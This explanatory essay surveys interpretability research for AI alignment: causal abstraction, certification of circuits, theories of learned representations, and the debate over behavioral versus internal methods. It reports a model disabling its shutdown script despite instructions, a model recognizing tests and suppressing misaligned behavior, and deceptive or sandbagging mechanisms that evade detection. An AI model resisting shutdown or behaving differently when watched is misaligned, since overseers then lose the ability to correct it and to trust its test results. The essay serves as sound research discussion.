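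The choice of inputs matters as much for artificial networks as it did for the zebrafish. An explanation of a network's activations that works on familiar prompts may fail on others, and recording more units on the same prompts won't reveal whether it does. Interventions help, but their results can also depend on the inputs, as they did in the parentheses networks.

Different networks may also use different mechanisms for the same task, as the simulated lobster circuits did. Complete access removes this uncertainty for a network researchers have examined, but what they find may not hold for the next network a developer trains.

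There may not be a simple mechanism to find, either. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes how Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the force of gravity, its answers implied different laws for different subsets of the data. The essay concludes that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb instead of Newton's law. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because it shows what the network learned after more training, not how it first predicted the orbits. If the conclusion is right, though, a correct description of the network would be a long list of special cases, and researchers could search indefinitely for one compact law without finding it.

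Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems that people already understand before trusting them on a brain. This is easier for deep learning researchers than for neuroscientists, because they can build small networks with a known mechanism and check whether a method finds it. If a method fails such a test, there is little reason to trust its results on a language model. Even a method that passes could still fail on a language model, because the network is far larger and nobody designed its mechanisms.

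## Whether internal descriptions are unique and can be certified

Someone with full access to a network can see all of its activations, but a list of activations isn't an explanation. Researchers want a short description, such as "this model carries the one when it adds", and several descriptions may fit the same activations. Anderson's argument about mental codes, that a change in one part of a theory can compensate for a change in another, could therefore also apply inside a network.

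### Swapping states between inputs

Causal abstraction is a formal standard for deciding whether a network implements an algorithm. Researchers propose an algorithm and map one of its intermediate variables to part of the network's activations. They then check whether changing the variable has the same effect on the algorithm's output as changing those activations has on the network's output.

Suppose the algorithm adds two-digit numbers using a carry, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. For 27 + 64 the carry is 1 and the answer is 91, while for 18 + 11 the carry is 0. If we run the algorithm on 27 + 64 but give it the carry from 18 + 11, it outputs 81. An interchange intervention does the same to the network. Researchers run the network on both problems, copy the activations that supposedly hold the carry from the second run into the first, and let the first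 run finish. If those activations do hold the carry, the network should also output 81. The share of input pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Because a network may spread a variable over many units, the usual method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the activation space. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it, the method rotates the activations from two runs, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. Training adjusts only the rotation, to make the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's.

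### Matching any algorithm to any network

A rotation can find a variable only if the network encodes it linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear encoding. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

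- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third conditions matter most. Because the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can compute the value the algorithm's variable would have. Because every output can be produced by some activations, the map can also turn the swapped state into one that gives the answer the algorithm requires. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, and the network needs only to preserve the input and be able to produce each output.

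Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. Their task was to identify who receives something in a short story, as in the sentence about Mary and John. With nonlinear maps, they matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also followed a 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to learn the task around step 3,000, but their most flexible map fit almost perfectly at every stage. A linear map's accuracy followed the model's performance more closely.

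A natural response is to restrict the map and test it on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. The learned map worked on new sentences when the training and test names could overlap, but it did poorly when the names were different. An ordinary test on held-out data would therefore have missed the problem. If researchers restrict the map to be linear, they will miss any variable that the network encodes nonlinearly.

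### Linear maps can mislead too

The carrying network, which holds (x₁, x₂) in its hidden layer and outputs x₁, shows that a linear map can also mislead. Suppose we describe its hidden layer by z = x₂ and w = x₁ − x₂. The output is then w + z, so the network matches an algorithm that computes w and z and adds them. For the input (5, 1), w is 4, z is 1 and the output is 5. If we copy in z = 3 from another input and keep w at 4, the hidden layer becomes (7, 3) and the output becomes 7, which matches the algorithm. The network passes every such test. This suggests that it uses x₂, but its readout ignores x₂, and the swap works only because changing x₂ with w fixed also changes x₁.

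In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found cases like this in language models. A parasite feature combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. In one model, they found a linear map under which swapping the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural, though English has no such rule and the model doesn't follow one.

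Their other example is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but a slightly more flexible linear map seemed to find one. When the researchers removed the two dimensions the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 percent. Models sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this doesn't prove that the dimensions play no role, and the model may still encode a carry in some nonlinear way. But it is strong evidence that passing the swap test isn't enough.

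Sutter and colleagues also offer a way to spot parasites by checking where the activations for unedited inputs lie. For one genuine feature, the subject's grammatical number, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the parasites, the activations for all unedited inputs lay in a region where the output stayed normal, and only the swaps moved them out of it.

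### Many circuits in one small network

Another approach is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task on its own, and then interpret its units. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used a network small enough to check every candidate circuit. It has two hidden layers of three units and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

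A search found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent ways to label each circuit's units as logic gates. Using swaps to test two candidate algorithms revealed 159 perfect matches between an algorithm's variables and the network's units, including some for each algorithm. The median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four didn't reduce it further.

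These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, even though a network might contain two copies of it. They also point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network can accept any explanation that works, just as physicists use two formulations of mechanics that make identical predictions. This is less reassuring in the case of the diamond in the vault, where one description might refer to the diamond and another only to what people believe about it.

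### The price of a certificate

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of whether a finite experiment can establish one particular claim about how a system computes. Let θ be the system's mechanism, the rule by which its states cause later states, and let F(θ) be a quantity that depends on it. A mechanism claim is a statement such as F(θ) > c. A certificate is a rule for stopping an experiment and asserting the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of ever asserting it under this rule must be at most α.

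In each trial, the experimenter chooses an action a, which means an intervention and a set of units to record. Let P(a, θ) be the probabilities of the possible results and w(a) the share of trials spent on that action. The information distance is

D*(θ) = max over w of min over θ′ of Σₐ w(a) · KL(P(a, θ) ‖ P(a, θ′)),

where θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false, including limiting cases. The KL divergence measures how much evidence an average trial gives for θ over θ′. D* is therefore the evidence per trial against the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials as well as possible.

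If D* is zero, some false alternative produces the same data, or others come arbitrarily close. A valid certificate will then assert the claim with probability at most α, however many trials it uses. If D* is positive, a certificate that is sure to succeed needs at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials on average, and He and colleagues describe one that approaches this minimum as α gets smaller. The 3/n bound for behavioral tests follows the same logic. If a system never fails, each clean trial provides about p of evidence against a failure rate of p, so with α = 0.05 it takes about 3/p trials to certify a lower rate.

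In an example where D* is zero, He and colleagues compare two systems of four noisy units. In the recurrent network, each unit computes whether an odd number of the other three are on. In the feed-forward chain, each unit after the first copies the one before it. The input sets the first unit, and the experimenter reads the output two steps later. The effects of the other units' starting states cancel out over two steps in the recurrent network. In both systems, the output matches the input 57.8 percent of the time.

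The two systems differ in integrated information, a quantity from a theory of consciousness. It measures how much less a system constrains its own past and next states after the cut that does the least damage. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits and the chain has zero. Trials that only set this input and read this output cannot distinguish the systems, however many are run. Recording one interior unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 on which system it is after about 17 trials. The systems' input-output behavior matches only at that two-step delay, so an experimenter who could read outputs at other times could also distinguish them by their behavior.

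### Certifying circuits in language models

He and colleagues then measured circuit size in 30 small recurrent networks, all trained to report whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence is odd. Each network read two different beginnings, and the researchers copied the values of some of its six hidden units from one run into the other before the sequence continued. The circuit size is the smallest number of copied units that makes the network answer, more than 90 percent of the time, as if it had read the other beginning. All 30 networks were perfectly accurate, but 10 had a circuit size of two, 19 had a circuit size of three, and one had a circuit size of four.

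A circuit's size depends on a threshold, so a different size doesn't always mean a very different mechanism. With a threshold of 95 percent, the circuit in one language model grew from two attention heads to three and then shrank back to two in the second half of training. The success rate of the best pair moved only between 93.7 and 96.3 percent.

Finally, they audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. For each task, they searched for small sets of attention heads that seemed to carry the answer, and ran a pilot study. Before the main tests, they recorded their claims and how much effort they expected certifying them to take. For example, in a test about capital cities, they copied the heads' outputs from a prompt about one country into a prompt about another and checked whether the first country's capital was now the more likely answer.

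Certification succeeded for 220 of the 223 claims tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim, and 89 percent of these counts fell within the predicted range. The three failures all involved a threshold of 98 percent in the smallest model. The sets tested most often succeeded 98.04 to 98.10 percent of the time, too close to the threshold to determine in 200,000 attempts whether they met it.

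The number of interventions needed depends mainly on how far the success rate is from the threshold. In one model, a set of heads for capital cities worked 97.3 percent of the time. Showing that this rate is above 90 percent requires at least about 74 interventions in theory, and the certificate used 100. In another model, the best set worked 90.7 percent of the time, which raised the theoretical minimum to about 11,000 and the number used to 14,093. Researchers usually just measure a circuit's accuracy on a batch of prompts. With 100 prompts, they would have accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 percent of the time.

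### From circuits to deception

A certificate protects against unlucky samples but not against misinterpretation. The audits provide good evidence that, on prompts like those tested, certain heads carry the information that decides the answer. He et al. note that their certificates also work for learned directions in activation space, but a parasite feature could be certified there too.

One example is enough to prove that some small set of heads is sufficient. One example can also prove that removing some direction stops a model from refusing harmful requests, which He and colleagues certified in five models with 120 to 200 tests each. Researchers might similarly certify that removing some direction makes a model stop denying a hidden goal. To call the mechanism deceptive, they would also need evidence that the model believed its denials were false.

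Alignment researchers often want to establish that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, which requires ruling out every candidate. He et al. could do this for pairs of heads, using 110,000 to 330,000 interventions per model, because they could list all the pairs. Nobody has a list of all possible deceptive mechanisms, and one of them might involve hundreds of heads or act only on untested prompts.

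Taken strictly, the claim that a model never deceives has D* = 0. For any honest model, we can imagine a deceptive one that behaves and computes the same way except on an arbitrarily small fraction of prompts, so its data can be arbitrarily close to the honest model's. No experiment on sampled prompts can therefore certify the claim, though a proof from the weights might. An experiment can certify that deception is rarer than some rate p, but if the deceptive model looks honest inside except when it deceives, this takes about 3/p trials even with access to internals. Access to internals reduces the number of trials only if a deceptive model's activations also differ on ordinary prompts, as the interior units of the two four-unit systems do, and if researchers know which difference to look for.

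## What a theory of learned representations has to explain

At present, researchers look for internal signs of deception by examining networks that have already finished training. With a good theory, they could predict those signs. Given the training data, the architecture and the training procedure, the theory would have to predict:

1. which variables the network learns to encode;
2. when in training each variable appears;
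3. the geometry of the encoding, such as whether a variable has a direction in activation space to itself;
4. how the variable affects the network's outputs on new kinds of input;
5. what the variable means, or why it represents one thing and not another.

Even partial answers would help. If developers knew that a model would begin to represent its grader's preferences halfway through reinforcement learning, they could compare checkpoints from before and after that point. If they knew the geometry of that representation, they could choose a probe that fits it. No theory meets all five requirements for a language model, but several meet some of them for simpler models.

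### Deep linear networks

Without its nonlinear functions, a network with two layers of weights computes ŷ = W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but learning still happens in stages because training adjusts two matrices that are multiplied together. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the equations that describe this training. They later used the solution to study how networks learn concepts in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, with a network whose inputs each identify an item and whose outputs list that item's features.

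For example, suppose a network learns about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The two animals move and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one feature of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this table of items and features into independent patterns. Each has a strength s, called its singular value:

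| Pattern | Singular value |
|---|---|
| What all four items share | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| Animals versus plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 |
| Oak versus rose | 1 |

Let a be how much of one pattern the network has learned, so that a starts near zero and ends at s. In the simplest case, each layer has one weight w for the pattern, and a = w². Training on squared error changes each weight at the rate w(s − a), so

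da/dt = 2w · w(s − a) = 2a(s − a).

While a is small, it grows like exp(2st), so a pattern with a larger singular value grows exponentially faster. A pattern reaches half its final strength at about time ln(s/a₀)/(2s), where a₀ is the starting value of a. If a₀ is one in a million, the difference between animals and plants reaches half strength at time 4.1, and the difference between canary and salmon at time 6.9. At time 5, the network has learned 95 percent of the first pattern and 2 percent of the second. It classifies canaries and salmon as animals, but it gives each about half a point for flying and half a point for swimming.

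A network with a single layer of weights has no such stages. Its equation is da/dt = s − a, so at any moment it has learned the same share of every pattern. The order of learning comes from having two layers and also depends on the loss. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to models that predict the next token, and finds that one way of reweighting a squared loss makes all the patterns develop at the same time.

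The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and small initial weights that already line up with the patterns, but the tendency it describes seems more general. Simon and colleagues note that nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, and that smaller initial weights, more layers and noisier training all strengthen the bias toward a few strong patterns.

We can also predict how a linear network will respond to new inputs. Suppose x₁ signals a coin and x₂ signals a wall. In training, the two always appear together, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and the correct output is 1. Starting from tiny weights, the network learns 0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂, so it will output 0.2 for a coin alone and 0.8 for a wall alone. Its one hidden variable blends the two signals, with more weight on the stronger one. This agrees with Brown and Young's finding that salient features help drive how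 agents generalize, though their agents were far more complicated.

But a linear network can only learn linear functions. It can't compute the carry in an addition problem or the legal moves in Othello, so a theory of linear networks can't predict how a network learns to represent such variables.

### Superposition

If a linear network has fewer hidden units than patterns to learn, it keeps the strongest patterns and drops the rest. A nonlinear network can do better by storing several features in the same dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This works when the features are sparse, meaning each appears in only a small share of inputs.

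In the smallest example, two independent features x₁ and x₂ each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network has one hidden unit h. It could store x₁ perfectly and always output p for x₂, for an expected squared error of p(1 − p). Or it could store h = x₁ − x₂ and read the two features as max(0, h) and max(0, −h). Both readings are correct unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and both readings are 0, so the expected error is 2p². Sharing the unit gives a lower error whenever p is below one third. When p = 0.01, it reduces the error from 0.0099 to 0.0002.

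The same idea works in many dimensions. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions usually overlap by about 1/√d. If k features are active at once, the others add an error of about √(k/d) to the reading of any one feature. With 1,000 dimensions and 10 active features, the error is about 0.1, compared with a signal of 1. A layer can therefore encode many more features than it has dimensions, as long as few are active at a time, which is why researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for these extra features.

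Superposition also predicts that a network should make mistakes on new inputs that combine features that almost never occurred together in training. However, the calculation starts from a list of features and their frequencies, so it explains how a network packs those features but not why they are on the list. Simon and colleagues include sparsity and the encoding of features as directions among the assumptions interpretability researchers rely on, and they want a theory that derives these assumptions from the data and the training process.

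### Word embeddings

Word2vec, a simple forerunner of today's language models, learns one vector for each word and gives similar vectors to words that often appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ the frequencies of the two words. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, studied a close approximation of word2vec that depends on the text only through the matrix

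Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

An entry of the matrix M is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. If the rows of W are the word vectors, training makes WWᵀ as close as possible to M. With vectors of 200 numbers, the model ends up encoding the 200 strongest patterns in M. It learns them one after another, following the same kind of equation as a deep linear network does. The theory determines everything about the vectors except an overall rotation.

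Researchers can therefore calculate the vectors from word counts without training anything. For 10,000 words of Wikipedia's vocabulary, the calculation took about 10 minutes on one graphics card. The calculated vectors scored 66.3 percent on a standard set of analogies, compared with 68.0 percent for word2vec. The three strongest patterns correspond to biography, government and geography.

In one well-known analogy, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) explains such analogies with a model in which words have yes-or-no attributes, such as being royal or female, that affect which words appear together. The model also explains why an analogy survives when researchers remove from the text every pair of words involved in it.

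Some concepts vary continuously instead. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, started from the fact that how often two months appear together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. If we move every month forward by one, the matrix for the months stays the same. The patterns of any matrix with this symmetry are waves. A month at angle θ in the yearly cycle therefore gets the vector

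(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …),

where a₁ is the largest amplitude and the later ones shrink. The first two numbers place the months in a circle. For historical years, which don't repeat, the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples. The predicted shapes closely match both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models.

Karkada and colleagues also set every entry of M for a pair of months to zero, and the circle still appeared. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, so the time of year affects thousands of entries, while the pairs of months account for only 144 of 625 million. This suggests that deleting the sentences that mention a concept most directly may not stop a model from learning its geometry, which matters to developers who filter dangerous topics out of training data. But months are an easy case, because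 so many other words carry information about the season.

The theory doesn't account for context. The word "May" is ambiguous, and when a prompt makes clear that it means the month, the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues can't yet explain why. They also didn't explain the geometry of hierarchies such as animals, birds and canaries, which *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) has since traced to word co-occurrence too. The theory also doesn't predict whether a model's later computation will use a shape the model has learned. Other researchers have found evidence that language models use circles to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November, but that evidence came from studying trained models.

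### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, compares entire solutions to a learning problem. It describes an idealized Bayesian learner, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability instead of choosing one. After n examples, the probability of weights w is proportional to their prior probability times exp(−nL(w)), where L is the average loss. Adding this up over all the weights near some solution gives a total Z. The free energy F = −ln Z is lower for more probable solutions, and for large n it is approximately

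F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where L is now the loss at the solution and λ is a measure of its complexity called the learning coefficient.

The second term reflects how many nearby weight settings are almost as good. After n examples, only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum keep much of their probability. If the volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε^λ, those weights fill a volume of about n^(−λ). So Z is about exp(−nL) · n^(−λ), and taking −ln gives the formula. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the weights with loss within ε of the minimum span a width of 2√ε, so λ is ½. With the flatter loss w⁴, λ is ¼. Neural networks often have a low λ for their size because many changes to the weights don't affect the output. For example, if a unit never switches on, its outgoing weights can take any value.

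Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.01 and λ = 10, and an accurate one has L = 0 and λ = 50. The simple solution has the lower free energy as long as

0.01n + 10 ln n < 50 ln n, or n/ln n < 4,000,

which holds until n is about 42,600. If we ignore smaller terms, the learner's preference then reverses very quickly. At 40,000 examples, it favors the simple solution by more than 10 billion to one. At 45,000, it favors the accurate one by about 2 billion to one.

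*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this to alignment. Suppose the accurate solution is the behavior developers want, and the simple one is a shortcut that follows their instructions on most training inputs. With too few examples, the learner ends up with the shortcut, even though the wanted behavior has the lowest possible loss, because the evidence against the shortcut doesn't outweigh its simplicity. This differs from CoinRun, where both goals earned full reward and the training data couldn't distinguish them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect shortcuts of this kind when developers try to teach a model thousands of pages of rules and exceptions.

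Their argument depends on the unwanted solution being simpler. If honesty had a lower λ than strategic lying, the same formula would favor honesty. Someone would have to estimate λ for both in a language model to find out which is lower, and λ alone doesn't show what a solution represents.

Bayesian theory also differs from real training, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge. Gradient descent follows one path through the space of weights, and it doesn't always end at the most probable solution. They hope that the solutions it finds change over training steps much as a Bayesian learner's most probable solutions change with more examples. In support, they cite small transformers trained on regression problems, which first approached a general solution and later moved to one with a higher estimated λ that memorized the training problems. This is suggestive, but deep linear networks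 also progress from simple to complex solutions, for reasons unrelated to Bayesian probabilities. Gradient descent could also get stuck, because it has to pass through the weights between one solution and another, whereas a Bayesian learner can shift its probability to a distant solution as soon as the evidence favors it.

The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* describes a way to connect the theory to a network's parts. Researchers calculate how a slight increase in the weight of one kind of training data would affect the loss when they disturb a single attention head. The results distinguished heads that continue earlier patterns in the text from other heads, and showed which kinds of text each group was linked to. The method estimates the effects of small changes in the data. For the large changes that alignment researchers worry about, the speaker can only hope that a few correction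 terms will be enough.

The table compares the four theories by the five requirements:

| Theory | Which variables | When | Geometry | New inputs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks | Strongest patterns linking inputs to outputs | Yes | Yes, up to rotation | Only for linear functions | No |
| Superposition | Takes them as given | No | Yes | Errors when rare features coincide | Takes it as given |
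| Word embeddings | Strongest patterns in word counts | Yes | Yes, up to rotation | No | Comes from the words |
| Singular learning theory | No, compares whole solutions | For a Bayesian learner | No | Small changes in the data | No |

A language model is nonlinear, has sparse features and learns from word statistics, so combining these theories would be natural. But according to Simon and colleagues, even the solvable nonlinear models don't yet share a common framework.

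### Whether findings transfer between networks

If different networks learned the same representations, researchers could work out a feature's meaning in one network and look for the same feature in others. Simon and colleagues cite considerable evidence that networks learn similar representations despite having different initial weights, widths, architectures or even training tasks. The similarity seems to grow as models improve, including between models trained on images and models trained on text. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes that all these networks are converging on one statistical model of reality.

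*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this evidence comes from how researchers measure similarity. A common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall arrangement of two networks' activations on the same n inputs. It gives a positive score even for unrelated networks, and this score grows with d/n, where d is the number of activations in a layer. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 chances of a high score by luck. Larger models are wider and deeper, so their scores can rise even if their representations have no more in common.

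To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each image's activations were paired with the wrong caption's. They repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, on many shuffles and found the score τ that only 5 percent of the shuffles exceeded. They then rescaled each real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s was below τ. If τ is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

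They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a different measure, which compares only which ten items are closest to each item in the two models. So better models increasingly match in which items they represent as similar, but there is little evidence that they match in the distances between items or in the overall arrangement.

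This agreement is weaker than alignment researchers would like. Two models can both place a photo of a dog near a photo of a wolf but encode the difference between them in unrelated ways, so a probe fitted to one model's activations may fail on the other's. The scores also average over ordinary pictures and captions, so they could be high for two models even if only one of them represents its grader. Researchers who want to reuse a deception probe on a new model still have to test it there.

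### The meaning gap

Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't settle what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a state becomes active whenever a network sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow in poor light. It may represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it may represent "horse or dimly lit cow" and always be right. If a second network has the same state, both readings fit it too. The paper suggests looking at the task a representation serves. A network that has to choose animals to ride has a use for a variable that represents horses, but not for one that also covers dimly lit cows.

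Existing theories mostly avoid this problem because someone supplies the meanings in advance. The circle of months represents months because each point on it belongs to a word we already understand. When no word fits, an exact theory of the geometry doesn't help us identify the meaning. For example, word2vec's hundredth pattern lies closest to words such as "northern", "worker", "Ireland" and "oak". The theory predicts when such a pattern will appear and how strong it will be, but nobody can say what it stands for.

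Simon and colleagues don't expect a mechanics of learning to close this gap by itself, because meaningful categories are hard to describe mathematically. Their example is the difficulty of writing a formula that tells dogs from cats using the brightness of each pixel. A theory of learning could still predict that a network will form such a category and how the category will behave, but someone would have to recognize it as "dog".

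For alignment, the important representations to explain are beliefs and goals. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) comes close to deriving a belief by analyzing how a one-layer model learns a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Such a direction could help a language model predict text, because authors who make one false claim tend to make others. But the same statistics would also produce a variable that represents whether the author is unreliable, which differs from whether a statement is false when a reliable author makes a mistake. A model that represents only the author's reliability might have no belief about whether a statement is true.

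What makes a variable a belief or a goal is how the system updates it and what the system uses it for. Suppose a theory predicted that the AI system guarding the diamond would develop a direction for "the diamond is on the pedestal". Three experiments could help to show what the direction means:

- *Show the system evidence that the diamond has gone.* If the direction encodes a belief, its activation should fall. If it encodes a goal, it should stay active, and the system should try to get the diamond back.
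- *Activate the direction artificially while the diamond is missing.* A false belief should make the system stop searching. A goal should make it start.
- *Give the system evidence that no person could see.* The activation should change if the direction tracks the diamond, but not if it tracks what people believe about the diamond.

To meet the fifth requirement, a theory would have to predict the results of such experiments from the training data and procedure. It would have to derive which inputs change the variable, which later computations use it, and how it combines with other variables to select an action. Theories of word embeddings derive only the geometry. Karkada and colleagues suggest treating the rest as a separate research program on how the pieces inside a model connect to produce intelligent behavior.

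A small agent in a game like CoinRun would be a practical first target. Experimenters can control how often the coin appears away from the wall, so a theory could predict which of the two the agent's internal variable will follow and when in training it will switch. They could then test the prediction by reading and editing the agent's activations and by moving the coin.

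## Behavioral research or representation theory: where alignment effort should go

Even if a theory of learned representations succeeded with an agent in a simple game, extending it to a leading language model might take many more years. Developers release new models every few months and can already test how these models behave. Alignment researchers therefore disagree about how to divide effort between explaining representations and behavioral generalization science, which uses experiments on outputs alone to predict how training shapes behavior in new situations.

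### The case for understanding models

In 2023, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that behavioral tests are a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but may not show whether it is aligned. If a model hides a skill, developers can fine-tune it on tasks that need the skill, and the training will push it to do better. A model that only pretends to be aligned already gives the answers that training rewards, so more training doesn't expose it. Hubinger wanted evaluators to also test whether developers understood what kind of model they had trained and why training had produced it, with stricter standards for more capable models.

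But nobody knows how to grade such an explanation, as Hubinger acknowledged. One idea was to have developers fix a fault by removing training data, which they could do reliably only if they knew where the fault came from. Checking the fix requires retraining, though, which may be too expensive for a leading model. Another idea was to check whether a proposed circuit is enough to reproduce the model's behavior, but a developer could pass that test by claiming that every part of the model matters. Hubinger's argument is a good reason to fund research on understanding models, but regulators couldn't yet make understanding a condition of release.

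In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. He wants an "MRI for AI" that could scan a model for lying, power-seeking and other faults, and would bet strongly on having one within 5 to 10 years. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before such a scan is ready.

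If those dates are right, the scanner could arrive years after the systems it is meant to check. Amodei concludes that interpretability has to speed up, and Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Anthropic had found only about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, while Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. The possible delay is also a reason to invest in methods that will work in the meantime.

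Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who work on singular learning theory, argue that trial and error stops being safe when engineers push a technology into extreme conditions, and they use the steam engine as an example. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland describes a boiler explosion that killed ten people in Norwich in 1817. A parliamentary committee then recommended safety valves, pressure tests and wrought iron instead of cast iron, decades before the theory of thermodynamics existed.

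This history supports both sides. The committee didn't need thermodynamics to make its recommendations, much as developers can test a model's behavior without a theory of its representations. Theory matters more when engineers have to design for conditions they can't safely test, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect advanced AI to create such conditions. They admit that the level of understanding needed for safety may be unattainable.

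Hoogland adds that nearly all alignment techniques are ordinary training methods with different data. If developers control a model mainly through its data, they need to know how data shape its internals and how those internals shape its behavior. But behavioral experiments can link data to behavior without examining the internals. Betley and colleagues used such experiments to narrow down the cause of emergent misalignment. A theory of internals is worth the effort only if it predicts effects that these experiments would miss or find too late.

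### The case for experiments on behavior

Behavioral research can be done on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps secret. This matters to outside researchers, who often have access only to a model's answers and perhaps to a fine-tuning service, though they may not know exactly how that service works.

Behavioral methods also scale easily. Researchers can give a larger model the same prompts as a smaller one without first working out how its activations encode information. More capable models can attempt longer and more realistic tasks, which makes tests more informative, but they are also better at recognizing tests.

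Another advantage of behavioral tests is that they measure the outcome people care about. If the worry is that a model will disable its own shutdown, testers can give it the opportunity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. While solving mathematics problems, the model learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

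After reading the model's written reasoning, the team suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the problems, it always complied. This is good evidence of confusion, and the team got it without laborious work on the model's internals. But a model with a weak preference for finishing its work might also comply with such a clear instruction.

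Experiments on outputs can reveal failures that nobody was looking for, such as emergent misalignment, and so can work on internals. In a project the DeepMind team describes, researchers used sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up and came across features that indicate whether a model knows anything about a person or place. Activating these features could make a model invent facts or refuse to answer easy questions.

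*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. In the strongest counterexample so far, behavioral tests had stopped working.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. The company's interpretability researchers then compared the model's activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent.

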